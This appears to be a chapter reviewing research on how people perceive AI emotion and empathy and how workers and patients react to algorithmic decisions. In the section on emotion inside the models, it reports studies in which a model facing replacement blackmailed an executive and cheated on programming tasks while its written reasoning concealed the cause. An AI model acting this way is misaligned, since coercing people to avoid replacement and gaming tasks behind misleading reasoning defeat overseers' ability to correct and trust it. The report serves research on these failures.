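If people see machines as thinkers without feelings, they should be more willing to hand over work that seems to need thought than work that seems to need feeling. Waytz and Norton tested this in six experiments in *Botsourcing and Outsourcing* (2014). They recruited Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and asked some of them about losing that work to robots.

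In the first experiment, 103 workers rated their comfort with robots taking over "thinking" tasks and "feeling" tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, comfort averaged 3.17 for thinking tasks and 2.57 for feeling tasks. Waytz and Norton report a *d* of 1.06, but their means and standard deviations give about 0.47 by the usual formula. The second experiment gave each of 266 workers only one description, so they couldn't compare the two. Comfort averaged 2.39 for thinking tasks and 1.75 for feeling tasks, a *d* of 0.59. All four averages are below the middle of the scale, so these workers were generally uncomfortable with replacement, and more so for feeling tasks.

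The wording of both experiments made the result likely. Workers read that feeling tasks "require the capacity for feeling and the ability to be emotional". Anyone who believes robots lack that capacity must conclude that robots cannot do such tasks, whatever the work involves.

The third experiment changed only how the jobs were described. Fifty-four people read about a heart surgeon, a maths teacher, a computer programmer, an accountant, a reference librarian and a translator. For half the participants, the descriptions of the surgeon, programmer and librarian emphasised emotion and those of the other three emphasised thought. The other half saw the reverse. Comfort with a robot replacement averaged 4.01 when the description emphasised thought and 3.34 when it emphasised emotion. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people do not have a fixed idea of which jobs need feeling.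 Employers or accountants could therefore influence opinion about automating accountancy by choosing which side of the job to describe.

Two further experiments changed the robot instead of the job, giving it a face that suggested emotion to make people more comfortable with it doing emotional work. In the last experiment, which was about human workers abroad, participants preferred to send thinking jobs, rather than feeling jobs, to countries whose people they saw as more robotic. People's preferences depended on how much feeling they attributed to the worker, and a stereotype about a nationality had a similar effect to the worker being a robot.

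### What people think is essential to being human

What people think makes humans special depends on what they compare themselves with. Benoît Monin, a psychologist at Stanford, points out in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) that when people compared themselves with animals, they named language, reason and logic. Dogs can also be frightened or pleased, so feeling does not set people apart from them. Computers now handle language and logic, so people who compare themselves with computers need a different answer, such as feeling.

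Monin and Erik Santoro studied this shift in four experiments with nearly 5,000 people, published in 2023, and called the result the AI Effect. They listed twenty human attributes, ten of which they thought humans shared with AI, such as using language, using logic and remembering things. The other ten, which they considered distinctive to humans, included feeling happy, feeling love, having desires, being moral, having a sense of humour and having culture. In a preliminary survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty, but the gap was large only for the distinctive attributes.

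About 800 people then took part in the main experiment. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, which machines seemed to lack. Santoro and Monin got the same result when they just told people that AI was improving. They had also expected readers to rate logic, memory and the other attributes shared with machines as less essential, but this did not happen.

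Only a few of the ten distinctive attributes are emotions, so the experiments show a rising value for the whole group of traits rather than for emotion in particular. The experiments also date from the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, as Santoro and Monin note in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They ask whether people who routinely use such tools still feel threatened by them.

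One later experiment seems to point the other way. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), participants rated their own agency and experience, and how uniquely human those capacities are, before and after reading a language model's responses. Afterwards, they rated both capacities as less uniquely human and their own agency and experience as higher.

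The two results are compatible because the questions differ. A trait can be essential to being human without being unique to humans; having a heart is one example. A person could read a chatbot's sympathetic answer, decide that feeling is no longer exclusive to people, and still think that a human without feeling would lack something fundamental. The materials also differ. An article about AI progress describes a rival, but a page of fluent answers shows people something that resembles a mind, so they may attribute some feeling to the chatbot. The rise in participants' ratings of their own minds may even be the same reaction that Santoro and Monin saw, with people insisting on their own inner life when they encounter a machine.

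Nobody has yet confirmed this explanation. An experiment could test it directly by asking the same people both questions, after some had read about a language model and others had used one. If the explanation is right, people will keep valuing human feeling even if they come to believe that machines feel too.

### How well language models recognise emotion

The claim that machines cannot understand emotion is easier to check than the claim that they cannot feel it, because psychologists measure emotional intelligence with tests that have right and wrong answers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five of these tests to six language models. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret,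 relief or sadness. In other questions, the test-taker chooses the best response to a situation, such as a colleague starting to cry ten minutes before a meeting.

Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the original studies of the tests. Schlegel and colleagues ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025 on models that included ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so newer models could well do better.

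Some of this success may come from memory, because the full question lists for several of the tests are public and could have been in the models' training data. Schlegel and colleagues partly answered this objection by asking ChatGPT-4 to write new questions for all five tests. They gave the old and new versions to 467 people, who found them equally difficult. A model that had only memorised the answers would have struggled to write new questions of matching difficulty. The tests are still narrow. They present a written summary that already contains the relevant facts, whereas a manager in a real meeting first has to notice that something is wrong. The answer key also comes from experts or from theories of emotion.

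Language models perform worse when people conceal what they feel. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 test items and used them to test nine models from 2025 in English and Chinese. They scored recognition as the percentage of correct answers. For conversation, they compared the models' replies in pairs and converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Five of the models scored as follows in English.

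| Model | Obvious emotion (%) | Hidden emotion (%) | Conversation (Elo) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 31.9 | 949 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7 | 38.3 | 1,041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2 | 33.3 | 1,079 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.9 | 25.8 | 1,164 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.5 | 23.3 | 1,263 |

No model scored above 38.3 percent on hidden emotion in English, although several did much better in Chinese. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without explaining why, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled the colleague's emotion as a sense of grievance, but the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction.

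The table also shows recognising emotion separately from displaying it. GPT-5 was the best of the nine at recognising obvious emotion in English but came eighth in conversation, while Kimi K2 was much weaker at recognition and came first. In a Chinese example from Lv and colleagues, a woman's husband came home late to their anniversary dinner without a present, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then gave a structured menu of solutions. Doubao, a Chinese model, described the contrast that had hurt her.

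Tone of voice is another weakness of AI models. *EmoS* (2026), a test of speech models, includes cases where a user agrees to a plan in a hesitant voice. Standard speech models often missed the hesitation and approved replies that just went ahead with the plan. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned well about the text, tended to overrate replies that made sense but had the wrong tone. A specialised model trained on worked examples of emotional reasoning did far better, so the weakness does not look permanent.

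People who say that a machine cannot tell how they feel are partly right about current systems, especially when they hide their feelings or speak in a tone that contradicts their words. They are wrong if they mean that machines hold little information about emotion.

### Emotion inside the models

An AI that recognises emotion could still be a cold calculator that knows people get angry but never acts as if it were angry itself. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, tested four language models on a game that tends to make people angry. One player divides 30 points between themselves and someone else. An observer with 10 points sees the division and may pay between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. Economists call this altruistic punishment because the observer gains nothing by paying.

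Liu and colleagues compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated participants, created by giving AI models different personas. Before deciding whether to punish, most observers reported how good or bad they felt and how strongly. The models reported worse feelings than the humans did after unfair divisions, and they punished more often. People punished less when punishment cost more and when the division was only slightly unfair. The models punished heavily as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and the cost affected them less. Among unfair divisions, the correlation between how good an observer felt and how often they punished was −0.19 for people and −0.73 for OpenAI's o3-mini, so by this measure the model looked more emotional than the humans.

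Liu and colleagues also ran the game without asking about emotions, and found that observers punished less. They take this as causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. The evidence is stronger for an effect of reported emotion than of any inner state, because a model that has just written a very negative number has that number in its text when it chooses, and it tends to continue a text consistently. The points are worth nothing to a model, which may be why the cost affected its choices so little. The experiment used older models, including GPT-3.5, and the two that reasoned before answering were closer to people in how they weighed costs.

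Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked inside a model instead of asking it questions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about each. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each word. For each emotion *e* they calculated

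*v*(*e*) = *a*(*e*) − *m*

where *a*(*e*) is the average activity over the stories about that emotion and *m* is the average over all the emotions. The result, called an emotion vector, is the pattern that distinguishes stories about fear, for example, from stories about emotions in general. Sofroniew and colleagues then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When researchers changed only the amount of the painkiller Tylenol that a user reported taking, the "afraid" vector grew stronger and the "calm" vector grew weaker as the dose became dangerous. The researchers could also steer the model by adding a vector to its activity while it worked. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version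 of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72 percent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero.

Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), adds that the released model rarely behaves this way. It also reports that steering the model towards desperation made it cheat more on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. In those cases the reasoning did not reflect the state that was affecting the model's behaviour, much as a person can hide panic.

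Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they do not imply any subjective experience. They attribute the patterns to training. A model predicts human writing better if it represents what the people in the text feel, because angry customers and contented ones write different things. Small models have similar patterns, which fits this explanation. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering them changed behaviour in models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters.

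In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that even the term "functional emotions" claims too much. They judge by what emotion does in a person, not by whether a model has a body or conscious feeling. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last as long as the episode does. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, where an emotion vector influences the next word much as any other feature of the text does. They also point out that brain scans of the same human emotion vary between people and occasions, so a stable "fear" vector looks to them more like the concept of fear than fear itself.

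Goldenberg and Gross are persuasive about the effect Sofroniew and colleagues demonstrated on the model's output, but less conclusive about what happens inside the model. They infer the absence of reorganisation largely from the network's fixed structure, and nobody has measured whether an active "afraid" vector changes which parts of a text the model attends to. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the network's activity, but note that the model can keep track of an emotion through a conversation by looking back at the patterns attached to earlier words.

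This work cannot show whether machines feel anything. Even if they feel nothing, emotion may still play a part in what they do, because representations of emotion can change a model's choices.

### The same reply under two labels

People also react differently to a kind message depending on who they think wrote it. Psychologists distinguish several meanings of empathy, including understanding another person's feelings, sharing them and caring about them. A written reply can only display these, so researchers can keep the wording the same and change the named author.

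*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. A language model wrote the replies, and the researchers presented them as coming from a human or from an AI. Participants found the same replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The difference was largest for replies that emphasised sharing the reader's emotion and caring about them, and smaller for replies that mainly showed understanding. Participants who guessed that AI had helped to write a supposedly human reply also rated it as less empathic. According to ScienceBlog, some participants preferred to wait days or even weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from an AI.

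This pattern closely matches accounts of mind perception. If people credit a machine with agency but no experience, they can believe that it understands them, because recognising emotion is part of agency, but they cannot believe that it shares their sadness.

The preference reverses when people don't know who wrote a reply. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite a meta-analysis in which people rated short empathic replies from AI above those from humans. The effect size was *d* = 0.55, or about a 65 percent chance that a randomly chosen rating of an AI reply is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human one. In most of the studies the paper reviews, the raters did not know the source and had not chosen it.

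Shi and colleagues studied how people respond when they know whether their listener is a human or an AI, and when they do or do not get the listener they wanted. In three experiments with 1,951 people, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. In two of the experiments, the researchers then assigned partners at random regardless of the choice, so some people who wanted a human got an AI and some who wanted an AI got a human. Everyone knew who their partner was and chatted by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

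Between 63 and 76 percent of participants chose the AI. On average, participants expected a human to offer more emotional support but also to judge them more. Those who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation clearly higher than any group that talked to a human did. Those who wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but they did not rate the conversation higher for empathy or enjoyment.

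To check whether the AI had written better replies to people who wanted it, Shi and colleagues had a language model score the empathy in its messages. The scores did not differ between people who preferred an AI and those who preferred a human, which suggests that those who had chosen the AI judged similar words more favourably. But participants sorted themselves into these groups, which may differ in other ways, such as how they use chatbots at home.

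After only five minutes of conversation, 70.1 percent of the participants who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Only those who talked about personal topics became more inclined to discuss personal matters with AI and less inclined to discuss them with humans. Talking to an AI therefore seems to weaken the belief that emotional support needs a human, whereas reading about AI strengthened people's attachment to human traits in the experiments by Santoro and Monin.

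### Whether unfelt empathy has value

Psychologists disagree about whether an empathic reply has any value when nobody feels the empathy. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues that such a reply lacks the most important part. Empathy takes effort, and people ration it. A friend who gives up an hour to stay on the phone shows the listener that they matter to this friend in particular. A chatbot gives up nothing to reply and will give the next user the same attention, so its reply cannot show that anyone is uniquely important.

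*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) discusses how AI's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, leaving aside whether AI can have empathy. Those people may be better off if they feel understood and cared for. Human empathy also has faults that AI might avoid. People tire of empathising, avoid doing it with strangers, favour their own group, and sometimes treat others unfairly for the sake of someone they pity. In informal tests, Inzlicht and colleagues found none of these faults in ChatGPT, but a few conversations are weak evidence of impartiality.

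Their praise is conditional on users knowing that they are talking to a machine, because comfort that depends on a false belief is manipulation. They also worry that tireless sympathy could make ordinary friends seem cold, that people could lose practice in giving sympathy, and that a chatbot could approve of selfish or harmful behaviour. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* makes a firmer case against empathic AI, predicting that people will stop asking one another for empathy and stop giving it.

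Much of the disagreement concerns what empathy is for. Inzlicht and colleagues focus on how the recipient feels, which a well-chosen sentence can improve whoever writes it. Perry focuses on a relationship, in which the sentence is evidence that another person has noticed and made an effort. The same distinction applies to judges and managers. An applicant may want a kind rejection letter, which software can write, or may want to know that somebody read the application and took it seriously, which no wording can provide if nobody did.

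The experiments on labels partly support Perry, because people find the same words less caring when they believe a machine produced them. This loss is not universal. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who wanted an AI and knowingly got one were the most satisfied. But the human alternative in those experiments was a poor one, five minutes of typing to a stranger who had joined the same study. People who chose a human and got one reported less emotional support than they had expected. Perry's argument is about listeners whose effort means something to the person, such as friends and family, and nobody in the experiments could choose one of them.

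## What people feel when an algorithm decides about them

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's sympathy can close the window, but a job applicant or an employee usually can't choose who decides about them, and the decision may affect their income. Many later studies of how people feel in that position build on Lee's 2018 experiment, which included the hiring story about Alex.

### Four workplace decisions

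In September 2016, 228 American adults on Mechanical Turk each read one of four short stories about a decision at work, made by either a manager or an algorithm. In one, Chris has to check a particular machine part in a factory. In another, Riley has to come in to a coffee shop that afternoon, at a few hours' notice, because customer numbers are rising. In the other two, Alex applies for a job, and Jayln's performance at a customer service centre is evaluated from recordings of past calls. About 28 people read each of the eight versions.

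Lee expected reactions to depend on whether the task in each story was "mechanical" (work assignment and scheduling) or "human" (hiring and evaluation). In a pilot survey, 21 other people rated who would do each task better, from 1 (algorithms) to 3 (human managers). Their answers matched this division, averaging 1.4 for work assignment, 1.65 for scheduling, 2.5 for hiring and 2.9 for evaluation.

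Lee also predicted that an algorithm's decisions would provoke weaker emotions, both positive and negative, in all four stories, because people respond strongly to intentions and an algorithm has none. In an earlier experiment, people reported more pain from an electric shock when they thought someone had chosen to give it to them.

The table gives the average ratings. High emotion scores mean good feeling, and 4 is neutral.

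| Decision | Emotion: manager | Emotion: algorithm | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work assignment | 4.70 | 4.61 | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Scheduling | 3.07 | 2.86 | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Hiring | 4.55 | 3.75 | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluation | 4.39 | 3.23 | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The results contradicted the prediction. For assignment and scheduling, emotion scores did not differ reliably between the manager and the algorithm. For hiring and evaluation, people expected the algorithm to leave the worker feeling worse than a manager would. Lee's test statistics imply a *d* of about 0.6 for hiring and 1.2 for evaluation, so the evaluation gap is large.

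However, the score shows the direction of a feeling better than its strength. A participant who expects Alex to feel nothing will strongly disagree with all six emotion words, which gives a score of exactly 4 once the ratings for the negative words are reversed. A participant who expects Alex to feel both intense pride and intense anger can also score 4. The experiment therefore shows clearly that feelings about the algorithm were more negative in two stories, but it provides weaker evidence about whether they were more intense.

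Nobody in the stories receives bad news. Alex has not yet heard from the company, and Jayln's evaluation could be very positive. Participants expected people to dislike being judged by an algorithm even before anyone knew the result. How people react to a good or bad result is a separate question. The scheduling story was the most unpleasant whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, because participants minded the short notice.

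The study's design limits what we can conclude from it. Participants rated the feelings of a fictional worker, not their own. The label "human task" means only that a small group of people in 2016 thought managers did the task better, so a human task need not involve emotion. Both human tasks involved judging a person, while both mechanical tasks involved only telling a person what to do. Participants may have disliked machines judging people, doing work they do badly, or doing work that needs feeling, and four stories are too few to tell these explanations apart.

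Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, and their grievances differed. Some thought an algorithm would miss good candidates whose résumés lacked the right key phrases. Others found it insulting that no person would look at the résumés. Later researchers have studied these grievances separately, so we can ask whether each one depends on the machine's lack of emotion. If people would be content with a human official who reads their file attentively but feels nothing about the case, missing emotion is not what bothers them.

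### Being reduced to a number

People may see an algorithm as unfair even when it treats everyone alike. Engineers at Google rejected their company's proposal to use algorithms in hiring and promotion, although management could show that the algorithms were as accurate as people and more efficient. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) describe this case in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* and attribute the reaction to what they call algorithmic reductionism. People assume that an algorithm turns a person's qualities into numbers and loses some of them (quantification), and that it ignores how the remaining facts fit together (decontextualisation). For example, they would expect it to count a drop in sales during a family illness simply as a drop in sales.

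In one of five experiments, 197 students read about a performance review in a sales department. Employees recorded short videos about their achievements and difficulties over the year. Either a manager or an algorithm assessed the videos, along with sales figures, customer surveys and overtime, and decided on a review that could affect pay or lead to dismissal. Both versions listed the same information, including the employee's facial expressions and mood. The students imagined themselves as the employee and rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Their agreement with statements about being quantified, such as that the process would "just reduce me to a number", averaged 4.80 for the algorithm and 4.03 for the manager (*d* = 0.75). They also thought the algorithm would lose more of the context (*d* = 0.44) and rated its review as less fair, at 3.87 compared with 4.35 (*d* = 0.39).

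A statistical analysis was consistent with the proposed chain, in which quantification leads to a loss of context, which in turn leads to unfairness. But the students gave all these ratings in one sitting, so the results would look much the same if students who simply disliked the algorithm had rated it poorly on every question.

An experiment with 199 online workers shows more precisely what people think algorithms miss. Participants read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff. They guessed that an algorithm would consider about 7.5 factors, compared with 6 for managers. They also thought it would give as much weight as managers to countable things such as hours worked, but less to leadership, attitude and potential.

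This grievance is mostly about competence, and a human team can provoke it too. Newman and colleagues asked 1,654 employees of a private university about a new process for promotions, layoffs and pay. Either a human-resources team or an algorithm ran the process, and it considered either measurable facts, such as hours worked, or qualities such as leadership and attitude. Staff rated the process as less fair when it relied on measurable facts, whether people or an algorithm ran it (*d* = 0.18). The complaint also predates the technology. Newman and colleagues cite research from 2003 in which job candidates disliked highly structured recruitment run by people because it made them feel like a number.

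The algorithm still scored lower than the team when it considered leadership and attitude, so telling people what it considered did not remove their suspicion. Derek Harmon, one of the three researchers, told the University of Michigan's business school that people believe machines can never really "know" them. That could mean that a machine lacks the relevant facts, or that it lacks the sympathy people use to understand each other. The experiments measured only beliefs about facts and context, so they give no evidence for the second interpretation.

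The university result also shows how much the size of the reaction depends on the setting. Employees knew that their human-resources practices were about to change, so the new process was not just hypothetical to them. Those in the team group rated the process 0.17 points fairer than those in the algorithm group did, a *d* of 0.11. This means that a randomly chosen person from the team group would give a higher rating than one from the algorithm group about 53 percent of the time. The effect was larger among the online workers who read about an unnamed company, with a *d* of 0.50.

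In the last experiment, Newman and colleagues told 213 students that they would record a five-minute video interview and that the best performers would go on a list for real job opportunities. The students had eight minutes to prepare, and learned that either an algorithm or a human-resources professional would score them. After they rated the process, the researchers cited a technical fault and sent them home without recording anything. Overall, the students did not rate the algorithm as less fair than the person. They rated the person as fairer only when the researchers explained the scoring criteria, such as posture and the quality of past accomplishments, because the explanation raised the human evaluator's ratings but not the algorithm's. Newman and colleagues take this as evidence that people doubt an algorithm can use the right information even when it has it. The experiment also suggests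 that a general dislike of algorithmic judgement, which was consistent in the written stories, can disappear once people have something to gain or lose.

### Uniqueness neglect in medicine

Patients may also worry that an algorithm that is right about most people will be wrong about them, because they think their own case is unusual. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge named this worry uniqueness neglect in 2019. Across ten experiments on medical care, they found that people preferred a human provider to an equally competent AI, and that this worry helped explain why.

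Three of the experiments used the same design to study skin-cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker implants. Participants compared provider X, always a human, with provider Y, who was a second human for some participants and a computer for others. They saw both providers' past performance, with Y's equal to X's, slightly better or much better. They rated their preference from 1 (X) to 7 (Y), where 4 meant indifference. At every level of performance, participants favoured provider Y less when it was a computer than when it was a human with the same record.

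The strength of this resistance depends on which numbers one compares. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-examined the published averages. When the computer performed slightly better than the human, preference averaged 4.64 for screening, 4.75 for triage and 5.25 for the pacemaker. When it performed much better, the averages were 5.97, 5.54 and 5.48. All six are above the midpoint, so participants preferred the better computer to the worse doctor, though less strongly than they would have preferred a better doctor. Better performance also affected preferences two to three times as much as the provider being a computer.

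In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reply that they agree people weigh their reluctance against other considerations, and that they had claimed resistance only with all else equal. On that reading, the two sides largely agree that people are less willing to use a provider if it is a computer, but that a good enough record makes up for this.

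In other experiments in the 2019 series, the reluctance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. Describing care as personalised addresses the suspicion that everyone gets the same treatment, without suggesting that the machine has feelings. Uniqueness neglect is therefore a doubt about whether the machine can adapt to the patient, and an unfeeling doctor who examined the patient closely would not raise it.

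If people stop worrying about uniqueness when somebody else is the patient, that worry is unlikely to explain why Lee's participants expected Alex and Jayln to resent an algorithm, unless the participants imagined themselves in the worker's place.

The remaining reluctance may have causes besides missing emotion. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) report preregistered experiments, with predictions and methods recorded in advance. People were reluctant to use medical AI partly because they found algorithms hard to understand, and partly because they overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions. A patient may trust a doctor's diagnosis because they think they understand the reasoning behind it, even though that reasoning is as hidden from them as the program's.

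A newer experiment suggests that the worry persists. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes a study in which 500 people wrote reports of a headache or flu-like symptoms, believing that either a doctor or an AI chatbot would read them. Reports for the chatbot were less useful for judging urgency and shorter, averaging 229 characters compared with 256. The difference also appeared among people who had the symptoms when they wrote. The researchers think uniqueness neglect is a key reason, since someone who expects a standard answer has little reason to supply unusual details. They also mention privacy and doubts about the chatbot's diagnostic skill, and any of the three could explain the shorter reports.

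### Lost recognition

Some of Lee's participants were less concerned about mistakes than about what it meant for a machine to decide. One wrote that Alex "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine". Others called it disrespectful for a program to evaluate Jayln. In the factory story, where the average scores hardly differed, a participant thought that Chris would be proud because the manager "has faith in him". People who think an algorithm has no faith in them can't take that kind of pride in its decision.

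Newman and colleagues left the study of respect to others, because they thought it mattered less in most of their experiments, where participants had no strong ties to the companies described. Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) studied it in *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*. They found that people do see bias in algorithmic evaluations, but argue that the crucial risk is that people feel these evaluations lack respect and dignity. An audit showing that a hiring program is unbiased would not address this complaint.

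Applicants and employees may also feel that the company has lowered their standing. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) ran five preregistered studies of how algorithmic management affects workers' status. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the studies included live sessions in which a manager built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, gave participants instructions and feedback. Participants reported lower status and more negative emotions under algorithmic management, because people take an algorithmic manager as a sign that their work is simple. Lee had similarly suggested that as companies automate the evaluation of a job, people may come to see the job as mechanical and respect it less.

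This loss of status comes from what the employer's choice implies about the job, whatever the employee believes about whether machines feel. An employee might draw the same conclusion if the employer moved their reviews from a senior director to the newest trainee, even though the trainee has feelings.

Studies of employees also suggest that people blame the organisation as well as the machine. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* (2026) links a stronger sense of being evaluated by algorithms to lower job satisfaction. Employees' feeling that the organisation treated them as less than human accounted for most of the link, and workload for much less. These are associations in survey data, so it may be that unhappy employees notice the algorithms more. Human resources professionals also worry that algorithms dehumanise hiring. *AI recruitment algorithms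 and the dehumanization problem* discusses a survey of them and observes that the ethics literature has paid much less attention to this worry than to bias.

Lost recognition is the grievance that most plausibly depends on something machines lack, but that something may not be emotion. To recognise someone's work, a manager has to notice it and think well of it. People class noticing and thinking as agency, which they grant machines to some degree, while caring about the employee would count as experience. Complaints that no human would look at Alex's résumé seem to be about attention, and a bored recruiter who read every line would resolve them. Perry's point about the effort behind empathy applies to attention too, since a program that reads thousands of résumés in a minute gives up nothing to read one. For Jayln, who may want a supervisor to be pleased when she handles a difficult call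 well, the supervisor's feeling could be part of the reward. Nobody has yet compared an attentive but indifferent human evaluator with a warm one and an algorithm. Such a comparison would show how much of the insult comes from missing attention and how much from missing warmth.

### Rigidity and broken promises

One of Lee's participants thought Riley's call-in was unfair because the algorithm would not consider how far Riley had to travel or what plans Riley had made. Another wrote that algorithms can't apply exceptions. In *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises*, Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues (2026) studied this rigidity, the inability to adapt a rule to circumstances, in a situation likely to provoke resentment.

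In two experiments, with 258 and 248 employees, participants imagined working for a robot manager that had broken its promises. Half of them had "Robo3000", a mechanical-looking robot they could reach only by chat. The others had "Lily Adams" or "Noah Adams", a robot with a human-like face, an office down the corridor and a friendly introduction. The promises concerned either money, such as bonuses and raises, or support, such as training and help with personal matters. Fousiani and colleagues reasoned that people expect machines to be good at money matters, so they see a rigid system at fault when a mechanical robot fails there, but find a human-like manager's failure more forgivable.

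In the first experiment, participants rated how much the outcomes they received reflected their work. Ratings were low in all four combinations, as expected after broken promises, and lowest when Robo3000 had withheld money, at 1.88 out of 7. The other three averaged between 2.21 and 2.42. Fousiani and colleagues had predicted that broken promises of support would seem worse. They revised the prediction after seeing the data and preregistered the new one for the second experiment.

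There, neither the type of promise nor the robot's appearance directly affected how fair the outcomes seemed. The expected pattern appeared only in answers to a new question about how rigidly the manager would follow company rules, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

| Robot manager | Broke promises about money | Broke promises about support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robo3000 | 6.13 | 5.36 |
| Lily or Noah Adams | 5.88 | 6.00 |

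Robo3000 seemed more rigid after breaking a promise about money than after breaking one about support, but for Lily and Noah the type of promise made no reliable difference. Participants who saw the manager as more rigid also expected less fair outcomes. Fousiani and colleagues conclude that human-like features can soften reactions to an algorithm's failures, but they urge caution because the results were mixed and because such features may make it less clear who is accountable.

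Their table gives little support to the claim that a human face makes a machine seem more flexible. For money, Lily and Noah scored only 0.25 points lower on rigidity than Robo3000, a gap that could easily be chance. For support, they scored 0.64 points higher. The experiments also had no human manager for comparison, so they can't show that people find algorithms more rigid than human managers. A human boss who denied a promised raise after two years of excellent reviews would also seem unfair.

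Emotion may play some part in this grievance. Pity can make people bend rules, as the judges did for the remorseful defendant in the war crimes experiment. But Riley's long journey is a reason to make an exception whether or not anyone feels sorry for Riley, and a scheduling program could take it into account if the company recorded it. Much also depends on whether the company lets anyone overrule the result. Similarly, in research on gig workers, who take single jobs through an app, *Developmental or evaluative?* (2026) attributes the harm of algorithmic evaluation mainly to its use for decisions such as penalties and access to work. Automatic sanctions, hidden criteria, one-sided customer reviews and the lack of room to negotiate make the harm worse. An app company could change all of these practices without giving its software feelings.

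### Real tasks and real pay

Evidence from people doing real tasks is more mixed than the evidence from vignettes. In the live sessions, people working under a GPT-3-based manager felt the negative emotions that Lee's participants had expected. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* also describes a 2024 field experiment on Mechanical Turk that found no significant differences between AI and human management in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to continue. Both results can be right because they concern different reactions. A worker may feel belittled by an algorithmic manager and still think it treats everyone fairly.

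The gap can reverse even for evaluation, where Lee found it widest. *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* (2024) reports that college students thought AI grading was fairer than grading by teachers. The study attributes this to students seeing the AI as more transparent about the information behind a grade. Patients, by contrast, resisted medical AI partly because it seemed opaque, so both groups favoured the decision-maker they thought they understood.

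Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, used the video game Minecraft for one of the most realistic tests so far. In three ten-minute rounds, 382 experienced players, recruited as workers, each tried to make an iron pickaxe while the manager's character watched. After each round the manager rated the worker as beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents). The workers had already rated themselves on the same scale, so the researchers could see whether the manager's rating was lower than the worker expected.

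The manager was a highly skilled human player, a human who saw an AI's recommendation, or one of two AI systems that actually did the rating. One AI applied human-written rules about how quickly a player should progress. It rated 1 percent of performances as advanced and paid an average of 18 cents a round, while the human managers rated 46 percent as advanced and paid 29 cents.

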